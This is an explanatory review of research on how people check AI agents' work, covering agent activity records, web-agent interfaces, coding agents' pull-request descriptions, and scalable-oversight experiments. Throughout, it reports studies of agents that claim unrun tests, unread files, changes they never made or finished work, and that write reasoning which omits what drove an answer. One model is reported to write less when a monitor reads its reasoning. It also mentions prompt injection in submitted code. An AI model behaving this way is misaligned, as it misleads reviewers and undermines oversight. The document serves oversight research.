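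A small calculation shows how little a sensible process proves. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the chance that the answer is correct is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) = 53%,

which is barely better than the 50% the person started with. Now suppose the person compares the answer with the page it came from, and that 95% of correct answers pass this check but only 20% of wrong ones do. After a pass, the chance rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 83%. These figures are invented, but the same logic holds for any check. A check is useful to the extent that wrong answers fail it more often than correct ones.

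Looking at the process did help when the plan lacked a step. One participant was judging a list of hikes that were supposed to be recommended by parents, and noticed that the agent never checked whether the reviewers had children. People also became suspicious when the agent worked differently than they would have. That suspicion protects them against strange plans, but an agent that imitates ordinary human methods well will seldom produce one.

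The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed support for every criterion they could think of. Others did not open every screenshot when several supported the same point.

Studies of chatbots that answer single questions have found similar effects, though less consistently. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed chains of reasoning. Their trust depended most on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and those who agreed more found fewer of the errors. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested people who knew that the AI lacked an important piece of information. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning. Agreement was slightly higher with brief reasoning, at 81.3%, and barely higher again with extensive reasoning, at 81.7%.

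In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave groups of 25 people hard science and mathematics questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw the model's reasoning accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, against 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. Those who saw the reasoning also accepted more of the correct answers, 75.0% against 60.4%, so on average the reasoning helped a little. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that a model's written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right.

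When people called the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they called the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged more accurately. Feeling that they understood how the model reached an answer was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

### A checklist linked to the full record

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the record contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot and highlighted the important part. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Half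 of the answers were wrong, and the researchers asked participants to spend about five minutes on each.

The study reports its results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary. Roughly,

g = (average with new interface − average with old interface) / typical spread of individual results,

with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the difference of 41 seconds is about two thirds of the spread, and the correction brings it to −0.65. The minus sign means that the new interface was faster. If the times followed a bell curve, about three quarters of the people using the new interface would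 beat the old interface's average.

People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48 (g = 0.18, less than a small effect). The new interface does not seem to have helped people find more errors. The averages that the study reports for each type of outcome are consistent with each other only if people rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The improvement came from correct answers, two of which people wrongly rejected with the old interface and none with the new one.

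The largest effect, 0.85, was on confidence when people accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| What happened | Confidence with the ordinary record | Confidence with the linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary record, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so they could have used their doubt to decide which answers to recheck. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both cases, so they could no longer use doubt this way.

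Twelve people are too few to estimate these effects precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 0.85 runs from 0.01, almost no effect, to 1.88, a very large one. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain. The saving in time could also be due to chance. The best reason to take the rise in confidence seriously is that it fits what participants said in this study and the one before it.

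The green ticks may have contributed to it. The researchers marked the checklists by hand and deliberately ticked every requirement that was met according to the agent's record, even when the agent had not met it. In the pizza order, they would have ticked "three items in the cart". One participant complained that a tick makes the system look completely certain. A real product would need a model to write the checklist, and the model could add its own mistakes.

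Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as a sum or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use a browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

The checklist had benefits beyond speed. Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions without reading the whole record. In a question about dogs, for example, the agent chose the most common breed, and a user who wanted a different one could see straight away that the answer did not fit. This helps with choices that depend on what the user wants, which an agent cannot get right by working more carefully.

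### How much a summary can leave out

A full record contains the faulty step, but people get tired or stop reading before they reach it. People may read a short summary closely, but it may leave that step out. Which is better depends on how well the summary's author chooses. A summary catches more errors than the full record when

chance that it includes the faulty step × chance of noticing it there > chance of noticing it in the full record.

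Suppose a run has 60 steps, one of them faulty, and that a person who skims all 60 has a 30% chance of noticing the fault, while a person who reads a six-step summary has a 90% chance of noticing it if it is there. Reading the summary works better only if the summary includes the faulty step more than a third of the time. Six steps picked at random would include it 10% of the time.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much agents' closing reports leave out, using records of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is not a reliable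 sign that something went wrong.

A report can reasonably leave out most actions, because many are dead ends or routine steps. It is more worrying that some reports included results the agent had not taken the action needed to establish. One listed all tests as passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also sorted the planned steps, the actual steps and the report's claims into six broad types, such as reading and writing, and compared their order. When an agent had followed its plan, the report resembled what it had done. The further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. Comparing only six types is crude, and a report can match the plan's order without being false. But if the pattern is real, an agent could abandon a sensible plan and still produce a report that resembles it. That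 would make a summary more misleading for the people in the Magentic-UI studies, who took a sensible plan as a reason to accept the answer.

An agent's record can be both short and complete if it gives a short account that opens into detail. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, reports that participants asked for this, and suggests that when an agent says it scrolled to the bottom of a page, the interface should highlight the bottom so that users can confirm it. The linked checklist also let people open the detail, but those who used it missed just as many errors. Even when people can open the detail, they may not open the right part or recognise the error when they see it.

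Laying out a model's reasoning visually may not help people check it much either. *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw reasoning text with two visual layouts of it. People judged 17 of 18 items correctly with the raw text, 16 with one layout and 17 with the other. But the items were easy, so the layouts had almost no room to improve on the text.

### Reopening the pages the agent used

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a system of the same name that aims to let people read less of the record and interact more with the agent's sources. After a run has finished, the system picks out the web pages on which the agent based its answer and reopens them as live pages, with the relevant details highlighted in red. It also repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, which users often have to redo themselves when an ordinary link opens the site's default page.

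In one example, a student asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent correctly sorts by price and selects the student filter, but it searches in Highland Park, a different city. Someone reading "searched for student apartments and sorted by price" would find nothing wrong with the method. In HANSEL, the user sees the wrong city highlighted at the top of the page, replaces it with "Detroit" and gets the right list, with the filter and sorting unchanged.

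Two of the researchers spent about 20 hours going through 96 records from two collections of web tasks to find out how much of a run matters. On average, an agent took 12.3 steps and visited 5.2 pages per run. Only about a quarter of the steps and 42% of the page visits were needed to trace how the agent reached its answer. The rest were failed attempts, abandoned searches, repeated information and routine navigation.

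HANSEL uses a language model to find the pages that a person would need. It selected 227 pages, including 182 of the 211 that the researchers had marked as necessary. Its precision was therefore 80.2% and its recall 86.3%. About one in five of the pages it showed was unnecessary, and it left out about one in seven of the necessary pages.

These figures do not measure how many errors HANSEL reveals. The researchers marked the pages that led to the agent's answer, whether or not the answer was right. A page that the agent should have visited but didn't is not in the record, so HANSEL could score perfectly without revealing the omission. Its instructions also tell the model to drop failed searches. In the aquarium ticket task, the failed search for a youth price was the best clue that the agent had made the price up. A user of HANSEL might still notice that none of the pages contained that price,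 but that is harder than reading a highlighted line.

When asked for the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, one agent relied on information from its model's training instead of a web page. In cases like this, HANSEL would have no page to display, so the user could tell that nothing in the record supports the answer.

### Timing only the correct answers

Fourteen people then checked the agent's answers to eight tasks, half of which it had got wrong. They alternated between HANSEL and an ordinary display that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. Both displays included the full list of steps, and people could also use a separate browser. They had five minutes per task and had to submit the right answer, not just notice an error.

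People who submitted a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display. They also rated the effort lower with HANSEL, at about 2.9 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.4 for the ordinary display.

Counting only correct answers makes sense for measuring how long a successful check takes, since someone who accepts a wrong answer after ten seconds has not checked it efficiently. But it leaves out the failures, which are what a person relying on the check most needs to know about. Suppose ten people use each of two interfaces. With the first, eight get the right answer and everyone takes three minutes. With the second, five get the right answer in two minutes, and the other five accept a wrong answer after 30 seconds. Among the correct answers, the second interface takes a third less time, even though it leads to five mistakes instead of two.

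Timing only correct answers can also mislead, because the interface can affect which tasks are counted. If a better interface lets people solve hard tasks that they would otherwise get wrong, those slow successes raise its average time. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences between tasks and repeated the analysis with all 112 attempts. They estimated a saving of 45 seconds across all attempts and 43 seconds across correct answers alone, so this selection effect does not explain the result.

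Including every attempt in the average time still does not show whether people were careful enough. In the invented example, the quick mistakes would lower the second interface's average and make it look even faster, so the time has to be read together with the accuracy.

With HANSEL, people submitted the right answer in 46 of 56 attempts (82%), and with the ordinary display they did so in 42 of 56 (75%). Chance could easily produce this difference. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one in 19 of 28 attempts with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, so even with HANSEL about a third of the agent's errors led to a wrong submission. There is no sign that the faster checks were less accurate, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss or establish a gain.

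The same caution applies to the 41 seconds saved by the linked checklist, because that figure also covers only the errors that people caught. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted wrong answers were also a little faster with the checklist, taking 234 seconds instead of 252.

### Reading an account and acting on the evidence

A person can check whether an account of a run makes sense and fits the answer by reading it, and whether it is true by opening the page. The participant whose pizza order was missing an item would have learned more from one look at the cart than from reading the whole log.

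In screen recordings from the Zhang study, people using the ordinary display kept switching between the agent's answer and their own browser, and some repeated the agent's sorting and filtering one step at a time. With HANSEL, they finished half of their successful checks (23 of 46) without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the ordinary display. Much of the time saved probably came from not having to reconstruct the agent's searches.

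The study does not show how much the live pages themselves contributed, because HANSEL also selected the pages and highlighted the details. Separating these effects would require comparing HANSEL with screenshots of the same pages with the same highlights. People rated the highlights as more useful than the ability to interact with the pages, although both scored well above 4 out of 5.

People were still overconfident when they acted on the evidence. Their average confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 with the ordinary display, a much clearer difference than the one in accuracy. Some used the pages only to confirm that the agent had taken the steps they expected, without checking whether those steps were right. People made essentially the same mistake with the flowchart.

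Active checking can also fail when an agent writes code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and the researchers had warned them that the automatic checks covered only the basics. They still failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

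In 65 of these 71 failures, people made at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 cases, the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work. In five others, people tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. To choose the refund test, a person has to consider that the code might mishandle refunds. People who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed one spent 5.8, which is another reason not to treat faster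 checking as better.

Such tests are easier to run on web tasks because the pages are live, but the user still has to think of them. In the first Magentic-UI study, one task was to list all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe website. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A list of visited pages would include the right page and a screenshot would show the right heading, so the user has to scroll past the point where the agent stopped to find the missing recipes.

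## Coding agents' descriptions of their own changes

Reviewers often read a pull request's description before the code, and sometimes instead of it. When an agent made the change, it usually wrote the description too, so the description can reflect any leniency the agent has towards its own work. A description can also be clear and detailed but still wrong, like the log that listed an item that wasn't in the pizza order.

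For the refund feature, the agent might claim work it did not do by writing that its tests cover a refund from start to finish, when they only test two files separately. It might omit work it did, such as making the code retry a failed payment three times. Or it might give a reason that did not drive its choice, by writing that it kept the delivery charge because of the shop's policy when it had copied the rule from another part of the program. A reviewer can look for the missing test and find the retries by reading the diff, but cannot tell from the pull request where the delivery rule came from.

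### Mismatches in 23,247 pull requests

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests that five agents submitted to popular open-source projects. To cover so many, they used an automatic score:

score = 0.3 × length fit + 0.4 × file fit + 0.3 × task fit.

Length fit measures whether the description's level of detail suits the size of the change. File fit measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, are among those that changed. Task fit measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and used the labels to choose a cut-off of 0.61, below which a pull request counted as mismatched.

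The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. It takes no account of what the code does, so it misses many false descriptions. Among the hand-labelled pull requests, it caught 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of the pull requests it flagged were clear mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true number would be about 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 = 550, or 2.4%. This estimate excludes partial mismatches, because the researchers counted them as matches.

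Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand into eight types. In 45.4%, the description included changes that the agent had not made, which they call phantom changes. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or unfinished. The score had flagged many of these cases, so the shares partly reflect what it can detect. It easily detects a mention of tests when no test file changed, but not a false statement about how refund code treats cents.

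| Agent | Flagged | Flagged requests accepted | Other requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 406 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Most of the gap in acceptance between mismatched pull requests and others, 28.3% against 80.0%, comes from Copilot. Without Copilot, the figures are about 62% and 82%. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". This suggests that many of the flagged requests were jobs that the agent announced and never finished. A project would reject an empty pull request even if its description were accurate. Mismatched requests were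 still less likely to be accepted after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but that adjustment does not separate the effect of a bad description from the effect of unfinished code.

Flagged requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. Only 115 flagged requests were merged, and a few very slow ones raise the average. The 112 in the study's breakdown by agent averaged about 34 hours, so the other three must have averaged about five weeks. The 40-hour difference, which Gong and colleagues describe as wasted, is waiting time rather than work. Flagged requests received fewer comments than others (0.37 on average against 0.64), so there is no sign that people spent longer reviewing them.

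### Why a high similarity score proves little

Two other studies of the same collection used language models to measure how similar descriptions are to code. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used a model called CodeBERT to turn each description and each diff into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, then scored how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.94 and people's averaged 0.93. With a second model, the averages were 0.83 and 0.78. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions match their code at least as well as people's do.

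A small example shows how a false description can still score well. Suppose a program counts how often a text deals with refunds, payments, emails, tests and converting dollars to cents, in that order. The refund code gives (3, 2, 1, 1, 0), because nothing in it converts dollars to cents. The agent's description gives (3, 2, 1, 1, 1), because it includes the false statement that the code converts the amount. The similarity is

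(3×3 + 2×2 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×1) / (√15 × √16) = 15 / 15.49 = 0.97.

The false statement lowers the score by only 0.03, although it concerns the fault that leaves the customer with 40 cents. A short, true description that mentions only refunds would give (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and score 0.77. Real models use hundreds of numbers without such clear labels, but they also compress a whole text into one direction, which a single sentence changes only slightly.

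The CodeBERT scores have the same weakness. Half of the agents' descriptions scored between 0.91 and 0.96, and none scored below 0.72, so the measure barely separates good descriptions from bad ones. The study also covers only merged pull requests, which excludes most of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues flagged. When they tried a similar measure on their own data, it flagged 60% of pull requests, and only 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

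Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents were better than people at describing single commits and slightly worse at summarising whole pull requests. For commits, the researchers compared each message with one that a model wrote from the diff. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. For pull requests, the researchers compared the description with the commit messages, and the scores were 0.86 for agents and 0.88 for people.

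Pham and Ghaleb think agents have trouble combining several commits into one account. That would matter for faults like the refund bug, which can't be seen in any single file. But the difference is small, and the typical agent pull request in their data had only one commit, so there was nothing to combine. The comparison for whole pull requests also checks the description against the commit messages rather than the code, so an agent that writes the same false statement in both will score well for consistency.

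All three studies use pull requests from 2025 or slightly earlier, so they describe older agents than the ones people use now.

### Overstated completion

An agent working with a developer in conversation usually ends a job with a report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the record of the agent's actions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

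This is far more than 1.7% because the researchers checked every claim against the full record, and a single bad claim was enough to count. The study's figures imply that roughly one in five individual claims was false or unsupported, and many of these errors were minor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used the same collection of sessions, found severe overselling in only 1.8% of them.

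Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often made real progress too. One agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done", leaving the pull request unchanged. Another raised a search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100 at a time. The sample includes only errors that somebody caught, so it is weak evidence about those that nobody noticed.

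Agents also overstate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files containing a few planted defects and to report how they had done the review. The files were short enough for every model to take in, but in 68% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 28% it did not mention the unopened files.

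Agents missed 58% of the planted defects in reviews where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32% in reviews where they had at least touched every file. They missed even more, 77%, in reviews where they admitted a gap, but readers of those reviews knew that something remained to be checked. The researchers made the tasks long and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates do not apply to everyday work.

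Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward a convincing report as much as finished work, because a grader who reads only the report cannot tell whether the work was finished. When agents were required to split the reading among several helpers, they opened more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

AI companies now measure this in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how often models made false statements about completed actions, checks and tool access in coding tasks. At the highest reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit such statements and left out its usual instructions against them. It also replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks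 with both models. An automatic monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, a category that includes overstated success among other problems, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's.

Anthropic reports improvement as well. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its earlier models to leave flaws in code unreported. Such rates depend heavily on which tasks a company tests, so they are more useful for comparing its models than for estimating how often users will see false reports.

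### Reasons that did not drive the choice

Researchers test whether a stated reason drove a choice by changing one thing in the input and seeing whether the output changes. Suppose an agent writes that it made the code retry payments three times for reliability, while an older file in the program also retries three times. If someone removes that file and reruns the task several times, and the agent stops adding retries, the older file influenced the choice and the description left it out.

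In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models test questions with hints that pointed to an answer, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. The reasoning the model wrote before answering usually did not mention the hint. A reader would have seen a plausible argument for an answer the model had reached for another reason.

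The evidence on newer models is mixed. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. Astra could also more easily control what it wrote in its reasoning, and could do more tasks without writing any. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Anthropic, however, says that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do.

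None of these tests covers the reasons in pull request descriptions, which an agent typically writes for a reader after making the change. Those reasons could be less accurate than the reasoning the agent writes while working, but these results do not establish that. The results do mean that a reviewer should not take a sensible reason as evidence that the agent considered a risk. A description could say the retries are there for reliability even if the agent never considered that a late reply could lead to a double payment.

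A reviewer rarely needs to know the agent's real reason for a change. If the agent cites the shop's policy for keeping the delivery charge, the reviewer can ask whether that policy exists. If it does, the code is right even if the agent copied the rule from elsewhere. Reviewers can also test an agent's explanation of how the program behaves without knowing what led the agent to it. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that blamed a particular component for missing sound, although nothing it had observed singled out that component. A reviewer could test that claim by replacing only that component and listening for sound.

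### What a reader can check cheaply

Some claims take only seconds to check, although each quick check leaves something open.

| Claim | Quick check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent added tests | Look for test files in the list of changed files | Whether the tests cover the likely faults |
| All tests pass | Find the output and see which version of the code it came from | Faults that no test looks for |
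| The code converts dollars to cents | Open the line that does it | Whether the program ever reaches that line |
| The agent updated every form | Search the project for other forms | Forms that the search terms do not match |

The list of changed files is the best place to start. It immediately shows whether a pull request is empty, and it can reveal work that the description leaves out, such as a change to the payment code in a request that is supposed to affect only emails. Gong and colleagues found that understated scope made up 53% of the mismatches for Cursor and 41% for Devin, so it is worth checking for changed files that the description doesn't account for, as well as described changes that are missing from the list. The list would not reveal the retries in the refund feature, though, because they are in a file that the reviewer expects to change.

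Test output is stronger evidence than an agent's description of its tests, if the output comes from the final code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the records. In four of them, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version. A reviewer can avoid this problem by comparing the version number in the test output with the one in the pull request, or by relying on tests that the project's own system runs after the agent finishes.

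An agent can also misread a tool's output. One agent reported "All clean" because a tool printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The tool can print the same line when it has found errors that it does not fix, and a later check found an error.

When an agent links a claim to a line of code, the reader can check that line instead of searching the whole diff. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button. Anyone who opened the right line would have seen the mistake. But a link to the right line does not prove that the feature works. The agent that raised the search limit to 20,000 could have linked to the line it changed, and the search page would still have shown 100 results.

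Reviewers already seem to want more than passing tests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), asking what most often convinces them to approve a change. For code written mainly by AI, 55% chose reasoning through critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for code written by people. These figures are self-reported, and reasoning through cases takes longer than any check in the table.

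A model can do some of this checking if it has the agent's record as well as its report. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for false claims, it found 60% of them. When they also gave it a procedure based on the kinds of error they had seen, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. The team wrote both the procedure and the labels used to score it, which may have raised the result.

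Reviewers can also save time by concentrating on claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of them claims that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, since an agent presumably has more to gain from overstating its work than from understating it.

The most common error, claiming that something is complete or fully correct when a required part is missing, is also one of the hardest to check. It accounted for almost a third of the 339 admitted errors that Yang and colleagues studied. One agent updated a form and reported that all changes were in place, but separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still worked the old way. A reviewer can confirm that the agent changed one form by opening one file, but has to search the rest of the program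 to confirm that it changed them all. If the refund agent claimed to have added partial refunds everywhere, the reviewer would have to find the monthly sales report, which the agent never touched.

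## Asking a model to explain the work to the person judging it

A reviewer who finds an agent's description of a change too thin can ask a model to explain it more fully. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, describes doing this every day. Litt has a coding agent turn each finished change into an illustrated page, and reads that page before the diff. The prompt, which Litt posted online as *Explain Diff*, asks for background on the existing system, the central idea with small examples, a walk through the code in a sensible order, and a five-question quiz. Some programmers add a part on how the agent tested the change. Litt included the quiz because readers easily fool themselves into thinking they have understood something, and borrowed the idea from essays by Andy Matuschak and Michael Nielsen that have questions built in.

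For the refund feature, such a page could help in several ways, but each part could also leave a fault hidden.

| Part | What it adds | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Background | How the shop handled refunds before, and what else in the program uses them | Files the model never opened, such as the monthly sales report |
| Central idea | A $40 refund followed from the staff's form to the card company | The 40-cent fault, if the model writes the numbers it expects and not those the code produces |
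| Walk through the code | api/refunds and payments/card next to each other | Lines the model considers routine, such as the repeated payment attempts |
| Testing | Which tests exist, and how to try the feature by hand | Cases that neither the tests nor the model considered |
| Quiz | A check on whether the reader has followed | Anything the model itself has misunderstood |

The walk through the code probably helps most with this fault, because it shows the file that uses dollars next to the one that uses cents, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember the unit.

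The worked example misleads the reader if its numbers are wrong. A model that assumes the code works will write "$40" at every step, and the reader will see a clear diagram of a refund that never happens. Litt's partial remedy is to have agents build small interactive tools. When an agent wrote a script to move Litt's website to an unfamiliar framework, Litt could only say, "I guess that looks about right." So Litt had the agent build a page that ran the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. A similar tool for refunds would expose the fault as soon as someone typed 40, provided it ran the shop's real code. If the model rewrote the logic for the demonstration, the tool could work even though the shop's code was broken.

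### What passing the quiz proves

Litt does not send code to colleagues before passing the quiz on it, and follows the same rule when reviewing theirs. The quiz works as a "speed regulator", because an agent can easily make several rounds of changes before its user has understood the first.

Other users soon found ways to pass without understanding anything. One commented under *Explain Diff* that the correct option was always the longest, and another that it was usually the second. With four options per question, random guessing would get all five questions right about once in a thousand attempts, but always picking the longest option would work every time. Better instructions can fix this, and one user has posted a version that shuffles the options and keeps them similar in length.

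The answer key is harder to fix because it comes from the same model that explains the change. If the model wrongly interprets an entry of 40 as a $40 refund, a reader who has worked out that the customer gets 40 cents will be marked wrong. That mismatch could be the most useful part of the quiz if the reader trusts the code over the key and investigates, but a less confident reader may accept the wrong answer. Another user pointed out that code from strangers can contain hidden instructions to the model (prompt injection). Someone who submits malicious code might also influence the page that explains it.

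Litt offers the method mainly to help people understand the code so that they can take part in the project and have good ideas about what to build next. Litt argues that agents are getting better at checking their own work, so finding bugs is a less important reason to use the method, but Litt still reads the diff. Understanding a change is different from noticing that it is wrong. A reviewer may be able to describe exactly how partial refunds are supposed to work and still miss the 40 cents, which a customer who knows nothing about code will notice immediately.

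### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Judging a model's work is harder when the model knows more about the subject than the reviewer does. Research on how to supervise such a model is called scalable oversight. A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed encouraging, because people who discussed difficult questions with a model answered more of them correctly than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts helped.

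In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. People did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain came from people simply answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

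The transcripts do not prove this, since people talk longer about questions they find hard, but they make it less likely that cross-examination explains the gain. The strategy explains only part of the original success, because the original experiment also used questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full. The strategy would have been of little use on those questions, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation about them and its result.

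A small calculation shows how the strategy can beat both partners without anyone examining the model's reasoning. If the person is always right about what they know,

joint accuracy = share the person knows + share the person does not know × model's accuracy on that share.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. This person gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% right alone. A model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%. The 12-point gain over the model alone comes entirely from questions the person already knew how to answer.

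Now suppose a newer model knows everything the person knows and gets 90% of the other questions right. Alone, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94%. With the person's help, it still scores 94%, because it makes no errors that the person can catch. The person also helps less when the questions are harder, because they know fewer of the answers. In code review, the strategy works for an engineer who wrote payments/card and remembers that it uses cents, but not for one who has never opened the file.

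### Twenty minutes of research on each question

Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments in which people could rarely answer the questions from their own knowledge. The questions, each with two options, covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and translation into Lojban, an artificial language.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after a free conversation with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had been right on three of the four. The participants' own first guesses were right 55% of the time. Half of them only had the conversation and got 69% right, significantly less than the 75% they would have got by copying the model. The other half first read the model's arguments for both options and got 73% right, which is not significantly different from 75%.

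According to the longer account in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw both arguments were clearly more accurate on questions where the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and this group's stated probabilities were less accurate overall. In 72 cases, someone got the right answer although the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, this happened because the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. So questioning a model can work, but a more consistent model would give people fewer contradictions to find.

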